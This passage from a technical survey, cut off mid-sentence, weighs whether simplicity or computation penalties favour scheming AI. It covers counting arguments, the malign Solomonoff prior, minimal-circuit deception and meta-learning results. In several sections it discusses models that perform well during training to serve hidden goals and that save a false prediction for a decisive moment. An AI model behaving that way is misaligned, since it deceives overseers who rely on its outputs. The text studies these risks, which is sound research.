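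Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those problems, and almost all of them fail on other sums, yet trained networks learn to add. Networks can fail this way, since other researchers have deliberately trained some that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Training evidently doesn't select at random among the functions that fit, and Belrose and Pope conclude that counting those functions alone is no guide to which one it selects.

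A comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* replies that Evan Hubinger and others associated with counting arguments never endorsed counting functions. One can instead count programs and weight each l-bit program by 2^(-l). In the parity example, 2^65,036 functions agree with the 500 labels. Written as full tables of 65,536 bits each, they have a combined weight of 2^(-500). The 60-bit parity program alone has a weight of 2^(-60), so weighting by length avoids the absurd conclusion about overfitting.

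Suppose that schemers and non-schemers share the same planning code, and that each extra bit halves a program's weight. A non-schemer needs g more bits to state the intended goal. A schemer needs s bits of code to work out that performing well now serves a later purpose, plus the bits that state its own goal. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all possible goals sum to at most 1, however many there are. The schemers' combined weight is therefore at most 2^(-s) times that of the shared code, while the non-schemer's is 2^(-g) times it. Schemers can outweigh the non-schemer only if s is less than g. If s is 50 and g is 30, the non-schemer has at least a million times the schemers' combined weight. If g is 80 instead, the schemers could together have up to about a billion times the non-schemer's weight.

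This calculation depends less on the number of goals than on whether the intended goal takes more bits to state than the extra reasoning does. If the search returns only the shortest program, a schemer's length must also include the full description of its own goal. Carlsmith considers this simplicity argument weaker than the counting argument, because simpler goals probably shorten the program only slightly.

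Carlsmith also discusses a counting argument for gradual training, which depends on how much training has to change the system. There are so many schemer-like goals that one of them may be close to whatever goal the system already has. Similarly, if someone lives near ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, the nearest is probably Chinese. But this is less clear if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighborhood. Turning a system with short-term goals into a schemer always means extending how far ahead its goals reach, which may be a large change whatever the goal. Earlier training has also already moved the system toward the goals that earn reward.

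Belrose and Pope also object that if "simple" means short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then "simple" just means "likely", and intuitions about which goals are simple prove nothing. The objection is good against claims about neural networks, where nobody has specified the language. It is weaker against claims about a program search with an explicit penalty, where the reference language is fixed and anyone can count the bits. Even there, the values of s and g above are invented, and no one has measured them for realistic goals.

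Both the counting argument and the calculation with s and g depend on the assumption that a program keeps its goal separate from the machinery that pursues it. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness and contrasts it with a messy kind, in which goals, beliefs and skills are mixed together in many local habits. For example, an experienced bond trader relies on rules of thumb that work better than explicit reasoning in the bond market but would fail in another. Carlsmith expects explicit reasoning to have the advantage when a program must adapt to many environments, and habits to have it when the program must act quickly in a few. Belrose and Pope add that a system with a fully interchangeable goal has to keep extra information that only other goals would use. A length penalty would remove this information unless the information also helped in training.

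### Agents inside a predictor

The Solomonoff prior, which assumes unlimited computation, gives every program of l bits the weight 2^(-l), however long it runs, and combines the predictions of all the programs that reproduce the data so far. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) credits Christiano with the argument that some of the most influential programs contain agents who predict well in order to gain influence.

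Xu begins with a deliberately awkward version of Python in which programmers must type each character of code ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to put ordinary Python code inside quotation marks, where the rule doesn't apply, and run it with one command. If the awkward language had a safety feature, these programs would bypass it. The shortest program for a task can therefore work by running another system, one with properties that nobody chose.

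The other system in Xu's argument is a universe. Because running time carries no penalty, a program can simulate a universe from simple laws and a simple starting state until intelligent life evolves. Xu estimates the length of such a program from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take about 4 bytes in the most favorable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and a method for reading output from one cell might take 2. Allowing for error, Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

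Inhabitants of this universe could work out that their physics is simple and that someone elsewhere may be using the Solomonoff prior to make decisions. They could then use the part of their universe that supplies the program's output to predict that person's observations. Accurate predictions would keep their program from being ruled out. At an important decision, they could give a false prediction that served their own goals.

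One objection is that a predictor that becomes inaccurate must be longer than one that stays accurate, because it needs extra code for the switch. Xu replies that the code contains no switch, since the program's inhabitants choose the strategy themselves. Another objection is that the inhabitants can't easily control the simplest places from which a program might read output. Xu answers that accurate predictors also need a complicated description of where in the universe the data come from. Different groups of agents might also cancel out one another's influence, although Xu thinks that a single simple universe could dominate, or that the groups could take turns.

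Whether agents dominate depends on whether their hypothesis is shorter than the honest one. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes Wei Dai's version of the argument, in which the real and the simulating universe have the same laws. Both hypotheses include those laws. The honest one adds our universe's starting state and a pointer to the predictor, while the rival adds a different starting state and a pointer to the simulation. Any difference in length therefore comes from the starting states and pointers. Wyeth sees an advantage for the rival, because agents would simulate only decision-makers, while the honest pointer has to pick out a decision-maker from among all the stars and dust clouds.

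A difference of 20 bits either way would give one hypothesis a million times the weight of the other. Xu's range for the simulated universe alone runs from 80 to 8,000 bits, so these estimates cannot show which hypothesis has more weight. Wyeth also lists many conditions that the agents' universe must meet. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis that such agents interfere also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

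Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument does not depend on program length. Matolcsi imagines humans asking an honest AI whether, ten years from now, their president will approve of having gone to war with aliens. The AI reasons that there are probably many low-compute simulations of moments like this one, run by agents who want to influence such forecasts. It therefore predicts what those agents would choose to show it. The number of simulations plays the role that short descriptions play in Xu's version. Matolcsi attributes the problem mostly to asking for probabilities. The humans should instead care about probabilities weighted by how much depends on the decision, and far more depends on it in the real world than in a small simulation. On this account, a different length penalty would not remove the problem. Matolcsi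 also doubts that the problem will matter in practice in the near future.

A review of Xu's post likewise argues that the problem isn't specific to Solomonoff's prior and can affect any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Christiano instead attributes the problem to "too much compute", which leaves open whether a penalty on running time would prevent it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) notes that even with an honest objective, training samples from a very large space of possible predictors, so one must still ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous one.

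Commenters on Wyeth's post disagree about whether limits on prediction error provide protection. One says such limits still hold if the programs have a maximum length and running time. If some efficient program of 1,000 bits predicts the data correctly, the combined predictor's total extra surprise over all the data is at most about 1,000 bits. Another replies that this limits the total error but not its timing. A false prediction that adds 10 bits of surprise fits easily within the limit, and agents inside the predictor could save it for the one decision they care about.

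## Whether charging for computation changes the winner

If too much computation is the problem, as Christiano suggests, the obvious remedy is to penalize running time. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that this would disfavor mesa-optimizers, programs that run their own inner search, in general, because the outer search would do better to work out useful rules during training and store them. They hypothesize that a penalty on description length has the opposite effect.

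They also conjecture that a circuit of logic gates cannot be a mesa-optimizer if it solves a problem with the fewest possible gates or the smallest possible depth, though they call this speculative. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

### How the form of the charge matters

In an example with invented numbers, each instance of a task requires 20 two-way choices, so there are 2^20 (about a million) possible answers, and each instance has a different correct answer. A 200-bit brute-force program tries every possible answer, taking one step for each. A lookup table stores 20 bits per instance, and its instructions and retrieval time are small enough to ignore.

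If only length counts, the table and the brute-force program tie at 10 instances, and the brute-force program wins beyond that. Levin cost adds 20 bits to the brute-force program for its million steps, which brings it to 220 bits and moves the tie by only one instance, to 11.

Penalizing every gate has a much larger effect. A circuit cannot loop, so brute force needs at least one gate for each candidate answer, about a million in total. If the table needs one gate for each stored bit, brute force has a lower penalty than the table only above about 52,000 instances.

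A more efficient search changes these figures. Suppose 60 extra bits of code let the program rule out whole groups of answers at once, so that it evaluates only 1,024 candidates.

| Charge | Brute force: cost | Brute force: ties with table at | Efficient search: cost | Efficient search: ties with table at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 200 | 10 instances | 260 | 13 instances |
| Levin cost | 220 | 11 instances | 270 | 13.5 instances |
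| One unit per gate | about 1,049,000 | about 52,000 instances | about 1,000 | about 51 instances |

Under Levin cost, the efficient search does slightly worse than brute force, because its extra code adds 60 bits and its speed saves only 10. Under the charge for gates, its charge is a thousand times smaller than that of brute force. A heavy charge for computation thus rules out brute force on all but very varied tasks, but an efficient inner search can still win after a few dozen instances.

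Penalizing depth discourages search much less than penalizing size does. A circuit can check all million answers in parallel, then compare them in a knockout tournament of 20 rounds. Its depth is that of one check plus 20 comparisons, however many gates it has. This makes the conjecture less plausible for minimal depth than for minimal size. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of work on penalties for computation, states a similar conjecture about deceptive programs for four measures: average steps, maximum steps, number of gates and depth. It also warns that many of the arguments lack precise proofs and may not carry over to neural networks.

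### Search on a fixed budget

Ordinary neural network training does not penalize length or running time in this way. Engineers fix the size of a network in advance, and a standard feedforward network does the same amount of computation on every input, whatever its weights are. Gradient descent searches for the weights that give the best results within those limits.

This weakens the compression argument for inner search. A short description earns little or no direct reward, while evaluating candidates takes up layers and memory that the network could have used for a better rule. If a network has 50 layers and evaluating a plan takes five, it can evaluate at most ten plans one after another. It could evaluate 1,000 plans side by side, but each would get only a thousandth of the network's width. Programmers, by contrast, have little time of their own and plenty of computer time, so they often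 write a brute-force search, which takes only a few lines.

Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. When training uses far more computation than running the finished model, they expect the outer search to do most of the optimization and produce a network of finely tuned rules. But they doubt that such rules are enough for games such as chess and Go, where most positions are new.

The argument from fixed budgets has other limits. It concerns only search, and a system can pursue a target without searching, as a thermostat does when it compares the temperature with a setting and acts on the difference. Search may also be the best use of the budget when a task has few regularities to exploit, as with randomly generated mazes. The argument also doesn't cover selection that acts through a short code such as DNA.

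The budget is also less rigid in networks that can store intermediate results and keep computing. Hubinger and colleagues expect such memory to favor mesa-optimizers because it relaxes an implicit limit on running time. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can take thousands of steps. According to Achille and Soatto, training rewards many of these models for reaching an answer quickly, which restores a penalty on computation in another form.

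Defenders of the inner-search view can reply more directly that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. A*, a standard path-finding method, explores the most promising routes first, using an estimate of the remaining distance. In a maze, this estimate can be the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring walls. This rule works for any start and goal, so a network would need to store it only once. Large problems also break into smaller ones that the same procedure can solve. General-purpose methods like these reduce the computation search needs and can be reused across many tasks.

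The reply shows that inner search can fit within a computation limit, but not that it accounts for most of the solver's performance. A system that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, so the result would depend heavily on which plans it generates. Comparing even a modest number still helps. If plan quality follows a normal distribution and the system can rank plans accurately, the best of 1,000 random plans is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. The first thousand evaluations provide most of the gain, so a tight limit on computation favors good guesses followed by a little search.

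Part of this dispute is about what "search" means. Some people use the word only for evaluating many candidates before choosing one, while others use it for any procedure that accepts a wide range of goals and returns a good plan for each. A penalty on computation works against search in the narrow sense, but not against efficient general problem-solving, which can be just as effective at pursuing a wrong goal.

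### The smallest circuit

In *Open question*, Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, an agent that does well for its own reasons, and suspects that it cannot. If a circuit contains an agent that predicts well because it has concluded that doing so serves its purposes, a circuit that predicts without this reasoning needs fewer gates. The smaller circuit also can't later conclude that it should stop predicting well.

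This intuition is hard to prove. An agent's useful work and its other reasoning may be too entangled to separate. In the extreme case, someone has scrambled the circuit cryptographically, and no efficient procedure can convert it into a smaller one that does the same job. A smaller circuit may still exist, but the proof cannot rely on an efficient way to build it.

The intuition also applies to only some daemons. Wei Dai points out in a comment that evolution gave humans goals such as eating tasty food and making friends because working everything out from the goal of having descendants would have taken too much computation. The smallest circuit for the same task might save gates in the same way. It would then keep pursuing these subgoals where they no longer helped. Christiano accepts the point and thinks the hope plausibly applies only to agents for which good performance is a means to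 something else. Penalizing computation could therefore make a mistaken objective more likely when the intended one takes more computation to pursue.

The question also has to exclude tasks that require an agent. For example, a circuit that simulates any program it receives will simulate an agent when given an agent program, however few gates the circuit has.

Paul Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) extends Christiano's intuition to any computation that doesn't improve performance, such as planning a deception or checking whether training is over. It argues for penalizing the average amount of computation rather than the maximum. Suppose one of 100 tasks requires 1,000 steps and each of the others requires 100. A program that spends 50 extra steps scheming on each easy task has the same maximum as an honest program, so only a penalty on the average favors the honest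 one, which averages 109 steps rather than 158.5.

Under Levin cost, that increase adds only about half a bit, so the scheming program would still win if its goal took one bit less to state. A penalty proportional to the number of steps would add much more.

Colognese acknowledges that the argument depends on the search being able to find, for every scheming program, an honest counterpart that does the same useful work and then stops. The program that uses the least computation may be a lookup table, so Colognese suggests testing candidates on other kinds of data during training. The approach would then rely somewhat less on the time penalty and more on the tests.

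One way to penalize average computation is to attach an output to every layer of a network and reward early answers. A program that was already deceptive could spoil its early answers to get more time. A program that can store conclusions from one task to the next can also reduce its penalty, because it needs to do the reasoning only once.

### When the smallest circuit has to learn

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that even the smallest circuit can produce harmful behavior. It uses "deceptive" broadly, for any program that generalizes in a malign way. The argument needs two assumptions about some collection of tasks:

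- The smallest circuit that reaches a required average score on the collection works by learning. It searches for a good policy for the task it faces and then runs that policy. The tasks might have the form "classify this image according to these training examples".
- On at least one task in the collection, the policy it finds is deceptive.

Hubinger then combines the collection into a single task, which starts by choosing one of the original tasks at random and then continues exactly as that task would. A circuit reaches the required score on the combined task if and only if it averages that score across the collection, so the smallest circuit that succeeds is the same for both. When the bad task is chosen, this circuit finds and runs a deceptive policy.

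The circuit searches for a policy that solves the problem, which is in a sense harmless, but the quickest search for a program doesn't find the quickest program. Suppose a 10-bit program solves a task in 1,000 steps and a 20-bit program solves it in 10. A Levin-style search needs about 2^10 · 1,000, or a million, steps to find and run the short program, and about 2^20 · 10, or ten million, to find and run the fast one. Finding the fast program reduces total computation only if the circuit uses it more than about 9,600 times. With fewer uses, a circuit penalized for its total computation does better with the short, slow program. An outer penalty on time can therefore produce an inner preference for short programs, with all the risks of a length penalty.

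A commenter on the post observes that the formal proof uses no facts about deception and doesn't require the circuit to search. It shows only that a circuit that is bad on one task in a collection is also bad on the combined task, and the same reasoning works for any other property. Hubinger agrees that the proof is more general, but says the story about learning makes the assumptions plausible. The argument therefore depends on those assumptions.

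### Hard-coding the answer

In a comment on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts the first assumption. People use machine learning because they can't write a program that recognizes images directly. The smallest circuit could contain the right policy for each task and a set of tests to determine which task it faces, even if nobody knows how to write such a program. If choosing the smallest circuit removes unnecessary scheming, it should also remove an unnecessary search and leave only the search's result.

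Suppose the earlier example also includes a 500-bit rule that gets every instance right using 500 gates. Brute force beats this rule on both length (200 bits against 500) and Levin cost (220 against about 509). When the penalty counts every gate, the table wins up to 25 instances and the rule wins after that, so neither version of the search ever wins. Shah's objection holds whenever there is a direct rule with fewer gates than the search.

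Hubinger replies that such rules may not exist for large collections of tasks. A table grows with every task added, while a learning algorithm needs about the same computation for each task. Hubinger's example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, whose graph is shaped like a bowl. Given enough different functions, it is hard to see how a circuit could do better than something like gradient descent. Shah concedes that a table cannot handle infinitely many functions, but still expects the fastest solution to combine good heuristics that solve the problem directly.

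A circuit can also learn a rule from data without searching through candidates. Suppose it has to work out from labeled examples which of 16 bits count toward a parity. Each example gives an equation, so with 16 independent examples, Gaussian elimination finds the answer in a few thousand operations, without comparing any of the 65,536 possible subsets. The examples determine the rule and leave no room for a preference among policies. If some labels are wrong, however, simple elimination fails and comparing candidates becomes attractive again.

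Hubinger's argument holds if the smallest circuit searches among policies for even one collection of tasks. It is therefore a good reason to doubt that penalizing computation can guarantee safety, but much weaker evidence about what such a penalty selects on typical tasks, where Shah's direct rules may well need less computation.

### Making the charge apply to the inner learner

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* suggests looking for a penalty on computation such that the program with the lowest penalty would apply the same penalty to any programs it searched through. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several attempts to solve it, none of which succeeded.

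One attempt models the inner search as a procedure that runs many programs in turn and regularly adds new ones. The ratio of steps run per program to programs added determines how the procedure trades running time against length. The aim was to find a trade-off under which the procedure with the lowest combined penalty would use that same trade-off in its own search. The model was too discontinuous to give a usable answer.

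Another attempt restricts circuits to trees, in which each gate passes its result to only one other gate. Because the parts of a tree share no gates, the smallest tree for several tasks should contain the smallest tree for each, so the guarantee would cover every part. But a tree has to recompute a result for each use. Squaring a number 20 times in a row takes 20 multiplications with reuse and over a million without it. The restriction probably rules out most programs that generalize well.

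Another design lets the model either answer directly or hand over to a learning program that others can inspect. The developers can then apply a penalty to the program that produces the answer. But if the model has access to the question, it can work out the answer itself and hand over a program that only prints it. Without the question, it has little basis for designing a suitable program.

Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to the question about minimal circuits. In a comment on *Open question*, Christiano describes how penalizing computation might still work. Suppose developers have a search method that penalizes computation, never produces deceptive programs and performs about as well as ordinary search. A model found this way might run an unsafe search of its own and base its predictions on the result. People evaluating these predictions,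 with help from AI, could consider how the model reached them. If they understood why the safe method was better, they would give more credit to predictions from it, and training would push the model to adopt it. Christiano says it is "totally unclear" whether this could work, and it requires a safe and competitive method to begin with.

### What a time penalty makes a solver learn

Achille and Soatto prove that a solver with unlimited time and a way to check its answers needs to learn only how to run a general search. In chess, for instance, a complete search of the possible moves would eventually find the best one, so training only saves time.

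The saving has an exact size. Let h be the series of steps that leads to a solution, T(h) the number of steps, and ℓ(h) the length of its code in bits. A Levin-style search finds h in a time proportional to 2^ℓ(h) · T(h). Training on data D changes the code's length to ℓ(h | D), so the search becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{\ell(h)}\,T(h)}{2^{\ell(h \mid D)}\,T(h)} = 2^{\ell(h) - \ell(h \mid D)}.$$

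With the best possible codes, the exponent is K(h) - K(h | D), the information that the data share with the solution. The formula also applies to hints. A prompt with ten relevant bits can make the search about 1,000 times faster, and a prompt that contains the entire plan leaves only the time needed to carry it out.

A time limit determines how much a solver must learn. If an untrained search would take 2^40 steps and the limit is 2^20, training must provide at least 20 bits of relevant information. With a limit of 2^30 it must provide only 10, and with a limit of 2^40 none. Larger models with more time can therefore score better while learning less, which Achille and Soatto compare to being a savant. They suggest subtracting a multiple of the logarithm of the search time from the reward, which is close to the time term in Levin cost.

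Under a computation penalty of this kind, the trained solver still searches, but it tries likely solutions first, as Levin tree search does with a good policy. This fits the view that most of the gain comes from good guesses. The search also depends on a checker. Without one, the solver cannot identify the right candidate, and brute force will find whatever scores best on an imperfect substitute.

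Penalizing computation time also changes the role of memorization. MDL keeps information about the training data out of a model unless it improves predictions enough to justify the added length, because extra detail can lead to wrong answers on new cases. When a checker can reject wrong guesses, they only waste time. Achille and Soatto therefore want the model to store as much potentially useful information as it can, because a fact that didn't matter in training may shorten a later search.

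Outside this setting, the two aims can conflict. Achille and Soatto describe an animal that has to predict how nearby things will move. The general laws of physics would give the right answer everywhere and might have the shortest description, but applying them could take too long for the animal to survive. It may do better to remember that feathers fall slowly, even though this is false in a vacuum. A strong enough penalty on computation time would select this shortcut over the general solver.

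## Whether size limits or task variety make a learned learner general

Achille and Soatto's animal has to carry either the laws of physics or a stock of remembered facts. An animal that can learn can instead work out a rule for each new situation from a few observations. Meta-learning produces solvers of this kind by training one system on many tasks until it can learn new ones.

In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) describe a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose species averages vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes's rule then predicts 13.8 cm, a little below the sample average of 14.3 cm, because most species are smaller. A recurrent network can learn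 to give nearly the same answer without anyone programming Bayes's rule. An outer loop shows it measurements from many invented species and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. After that, the weights stay fixed, and the network learns about a new species only through the values it carries from one measurement to the next.

No predictor has a lower expected surprise, averaged over the species in training, than Bayes's rule with the correct prior, so training pushes the network toward that rule. This holds only for species from the same distribution, so it doesn't show how well the network would predict the lengths of other species, such as whales.

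A length penalty has different effects depending on whether it applies to the learner (here, the network's weights) or to the model the learner forms of each new task (here, its estimate for one species).

### A cap on the size of the learner

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, limited the size of the learner. Their main task was the two-armed bandit, in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. A player who always picks the machine that has paid best so far can get stuck with the worse one, so exploring helps. At each step, a recurrent network received its last choice and reward and output the probability of choosing each machine next. Binz and Schulz trained the network on many pairs of machines to maximize its total reward over ten choices.

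The cap applied to the network's weights W. Training produced a probability distribution q over the values of the weights, rather than a single value for each, and this distribution had to satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}[\,q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\,] \le C,$$

where p is a prior distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over values drawn from q. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

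This divergence is a description length because of a method called bits-back coding. A sender draws a value from q and transmits it in a code based on p, which takes -log₂ p bits. The draw uses -log₂ q random bits, which the sender can take from another message that needs sending. A receiver who can reconstruct q recovers those bits, so the net length is the difference between the two, which averages to the KL divergence.

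Suppose p is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight whose q is the same as p adds 0 nats, because any typical value will do. A weight that has to be 1, give or take 0.1, adds 2.3 nats, and one that has to be 1, give or take 0.01, adds 4.6. The cap therefore limits how many weights can be set and how precisely.

Binz and Schulz trained networks with caps from 1 to 10,000 nats and described their choices with a formula from earlier work on human exploration:

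$$P(\text{first machine}) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2\,RU + w_3\,\frac{V}{TU}\right).$$

V is the difference between the machines' estimated averages, RU is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and TU is the total uncertainty. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. A large w₁ means the network prefers the machine with the higher estimated average, with a fixed amount of noise. A large w₂ means it gives a bonus to the less familiar machine. A large w₃ corresponds to Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one plausible average for each machine from its current beliefs and picks the machine with the higher draw. The player explores a lot at first and less as it learns.

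| Cap | What the choices depended on |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 nats | Mostly noise, with a weak preference for the better average (average coefficient 0.15) |
| 100 to 1,000 nats | Increasingly Thompson sampling, with a minor influence of the average alone (0.19) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 nats | Still more Thompson sampling, with a small bonus for uncertainty (0.23) |

The tightest caps thus removed the network's ability to track its uncertainty, which a learner needs to adjust its exploration to a new problem. A running average takes few bits to implement, while tracking uncertainty takes more. This is underfitting, as with Abudy and colleagues' slightly wrong network for Dyck-2, except that here the caps simplified a learning method.

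A second experiment used the Iowa Gambling Task, which has four options. Two pay 100 points per choice but carry occasional penalties that average 125, for an average loss of 25 points. The other two pay 50 and carry penalties that average 25, for an average gain of 25. Binz and Schulz trained networks on random problems of the same general form and then tested them on this one. Networks with a high cap mostly chose the profitable options, and networks with a sufficiently low cap mostly chose the losing ones. Binz and Schulz explain that the fixed payment is easier to estimate than the irregular penalty, so a network with few bits relies on the payment. Payments and penalties were independent in training, so a higher payment usually meant a better option. The small networks learned this shortcut, which fails in the Iowa task because the higher-paying options also carry larger penalties.

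The results of both experiments also match data on people. In the two-armed task, the capped networks described 32 of 44 participants better than the standard exploration formulas did. In the Iowa task, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex make the same mistake as the small networks. In a third task, networks with higher caps were more inclined to try the less familiar option when many choices remained. People show the same change as they grow from adolescents into adults, but the effect of age was about twice as large.

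Binz and Schulz suggest that a low description length might produce strategies that work across domains, but they tested only small bandit problems. In one of these, the Iowa task, the smaller networks did worse. Their results are evidence that a learner needs a minimum number of bits to adapt at all, but don't show whether a moderate limit helps.

### Weights written by a smaller network

Another way to limit a learner's size is to have a small network generate the weights of a large one, as Schmidhuber generated weights with short programs. The motivation is biological. The human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, while a list of the connections in the cortex might take 10¹⁵, so the genome can contain only rules for wiring. Some researchers call this limit the genomic bottleneck. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure toward compression to be strongest under this kind of limit.

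Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, gave every unit of a large network a binary label. A small "genomic" network took the labels of two units and output the weight of the connection between them. In each round of training, the large network trained briefly on its task, the small one learned to reproduce the resulting weights, and the large network started the next round from this imperfect copy.

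On handwritten digits, a genomic network with 1,973 parameters generated a network with 636,010. The generated network classified 94% of test digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. A genomic network with 613 parameters produced one that scored 79%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before further training, compared with 89% after full training. Further training raised accuracy at the usual rate, so compression improved the large network's starting accuracy but not how fast it learned.

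Shuvaev and colleagues also moved compressed networks to new tasks, with mixed results.

| Original task | What they transferred | New task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Whole network | Pictures of clothing | Slower learning than from random weights |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Whole network | Photographs of house numbers | As fast as with uncompressed weights |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | First layer | Photographs of house numbers | 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for uncompressed weights |
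| CIFAR-10 photographs | Last two layers | Photographs of house numbers | Slower learning than from random weights |
| Simulated running animal | Whole network | The same with 50% stronger gravity | Faster relearning than with uncompressed weights |

Compression kept whatever the original task required, which helped on a new task only if that task required it too. In an image network, for example, the first layers respond to simple patterns that occur in most pictures, while the last layers separate the particular classes in the training data. The running animal is the strongest evidence for the bottleneck. Without compression, it often learned to tumble forward or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running but worked badly under stronger gravity. Networks with mild compression, by a factor of 4.9, learned only ordinary running.

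*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the method to recurrent networks. On parity and one other task, the generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones and had far more compressible weights. Their efficiency advantage also grew with task complexity. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the size limit to the rules that change connections during learning, so that a few simple rules can adapt a large network.

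### A penalty on the models that the learner forms

In in-context learning, a large language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Large models can often do this from only a few examples. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) show in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the usual way of training such models already penalizes the complexity of what they infer from the examples.

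Their argument uses the prequential code, whose length for a dataset d₁, ..., dₙ and a learner T is

$$L(D;T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{T(d_1,\dots,d_{t-1})}(d_t),$$

where T(d₁, ..., d_{t-1}) is the model that the learner forms from the earlier items. Training a sequence model to predict the next item minimizes exactly this sum. The prompt so far supplies the earlier items, and the network's activations hold the model formed from them. When the training data consist of many datasets, each with its own underlying rule, training minimizes the average code length over all of them.

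Suppose each task uses one of 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely rules, and the examples always suffice to identify it. A learner that gives equal weight to every rule still consistent with the examples accumulates 20 bits of surprise while identifying the rule and none afterward, because it takes 20 bits to pick out one rule in 2²⁰. If half of all tasks used the same rule, a learner could give that rule half of its initial probability and identify it after one bit of surprise. Each rule thus has a length in the learner's code, and rules that are common in training have short codes.

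Elmoznino and colleagues tested the effect of this objective by training the same transformer in two ways. One version predicted new examples, as usual. The other predicted examples already in its context, which rewards only fitting the data. The tasks were linear regression, sums of sine waves and Mastermind, a game in which a player infers a hidden code from partial feedback on guesses. The version that predicted new examples did better on all three tasks when given few examples, and the two did equally well when given many. In a separate test with polynomial curves, the version that predicted old examples used high powers of x to fit the noise, while the other stayed close to the true curve.

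Next-item training can also produce learners that underfit. On Mastermind, an ordinary network trained from scratch by gradient descent on a single code did worse than the transformer with few examples but better with many. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a transformer has to fit its model of the task into its activations and compute it in one pass, whereas gradient descent can use all of a network's weights and run for as long as necessary. Of the four architectures they compared, only a standard transformer did well on Mastermind, but it did worse than two state-space models (a type of recurrent network) on sequences from hidden Markov models, which switch at random between unobserved states.

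They also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on Mastermind. It predicted worse than a small transformer trained on Mastermind, and even worse than a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer so far. The result is weak evidence about current models, but it illustrates a limit of the theory, which guarantees short codes only on average over the training tasks, not on new kinds of task.

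The penalty also omits the length of the learner, T, which a full description of a dataset would include. If training uses only 16 of the million rules, a learner that has stored those 16 can identify the right one with 4 bits of surprise instead of 20. Next-item training rewards this memorization, although the learner will then fail on all the other rules. Elmoznino and colleagues rely on the variety of training tasks to prevent it.

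### Memorizing tasks or learning to infer them

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, measured how much task variety it takes to make a learned learner general. They trained transformers only on sequences from D tasks drawn from a distribution, with D between 4 and 4,096. In each of three settings, they compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is one of the D training tasks, while the generalizing predictor assumes only that it comes from the same distribution.

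| Setting | Task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Predict the type of the next ball drawn from an urn | Works out which training urns could have produced the draws and averages their proportions | Counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count |
| Linear regression | Predict y from x, given earlier noisy pairs | Averages the training tasks' coefficients, weighted by how well each set fits | Fits new coefficients by ridge regression, a standard method |
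| Classification | Label a noisy copy of an item shown earlier | Recalls the item's label from training | Copies the label of the most similar item in the sequence |

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 50% red balls and one with 60%, and eight of ten balls drawn from a new urn are red. The memorizing predictor gives the 60% urn a probability of 0.73 and predicts red with probability 0.57. The generalizing predictor predicts red with probability (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. If the new urn holds 80% red balls, more draws will bring the generalizing predictor's estimate toward 0.8, but the memorizing predictor's estimate can never go above 0.6.

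In all three settings, transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they first behaved more like the generalizing predictor, then more like the memorizing one as training continued. Others had already found parts of this pattern. Louis Kirsch and colleagues had shown the effect of task variety using rearranged images of digits, and Allan Raventós and colleagues had found a threshold number of tasks in linear regression. Aaditya Singh and colleagues had described general in-context learning that disappears with further training.

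Wurgaft and colleagues explain the whole pattern as a trade-off between fit and length. In their model, the transformer's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor after N training steps are

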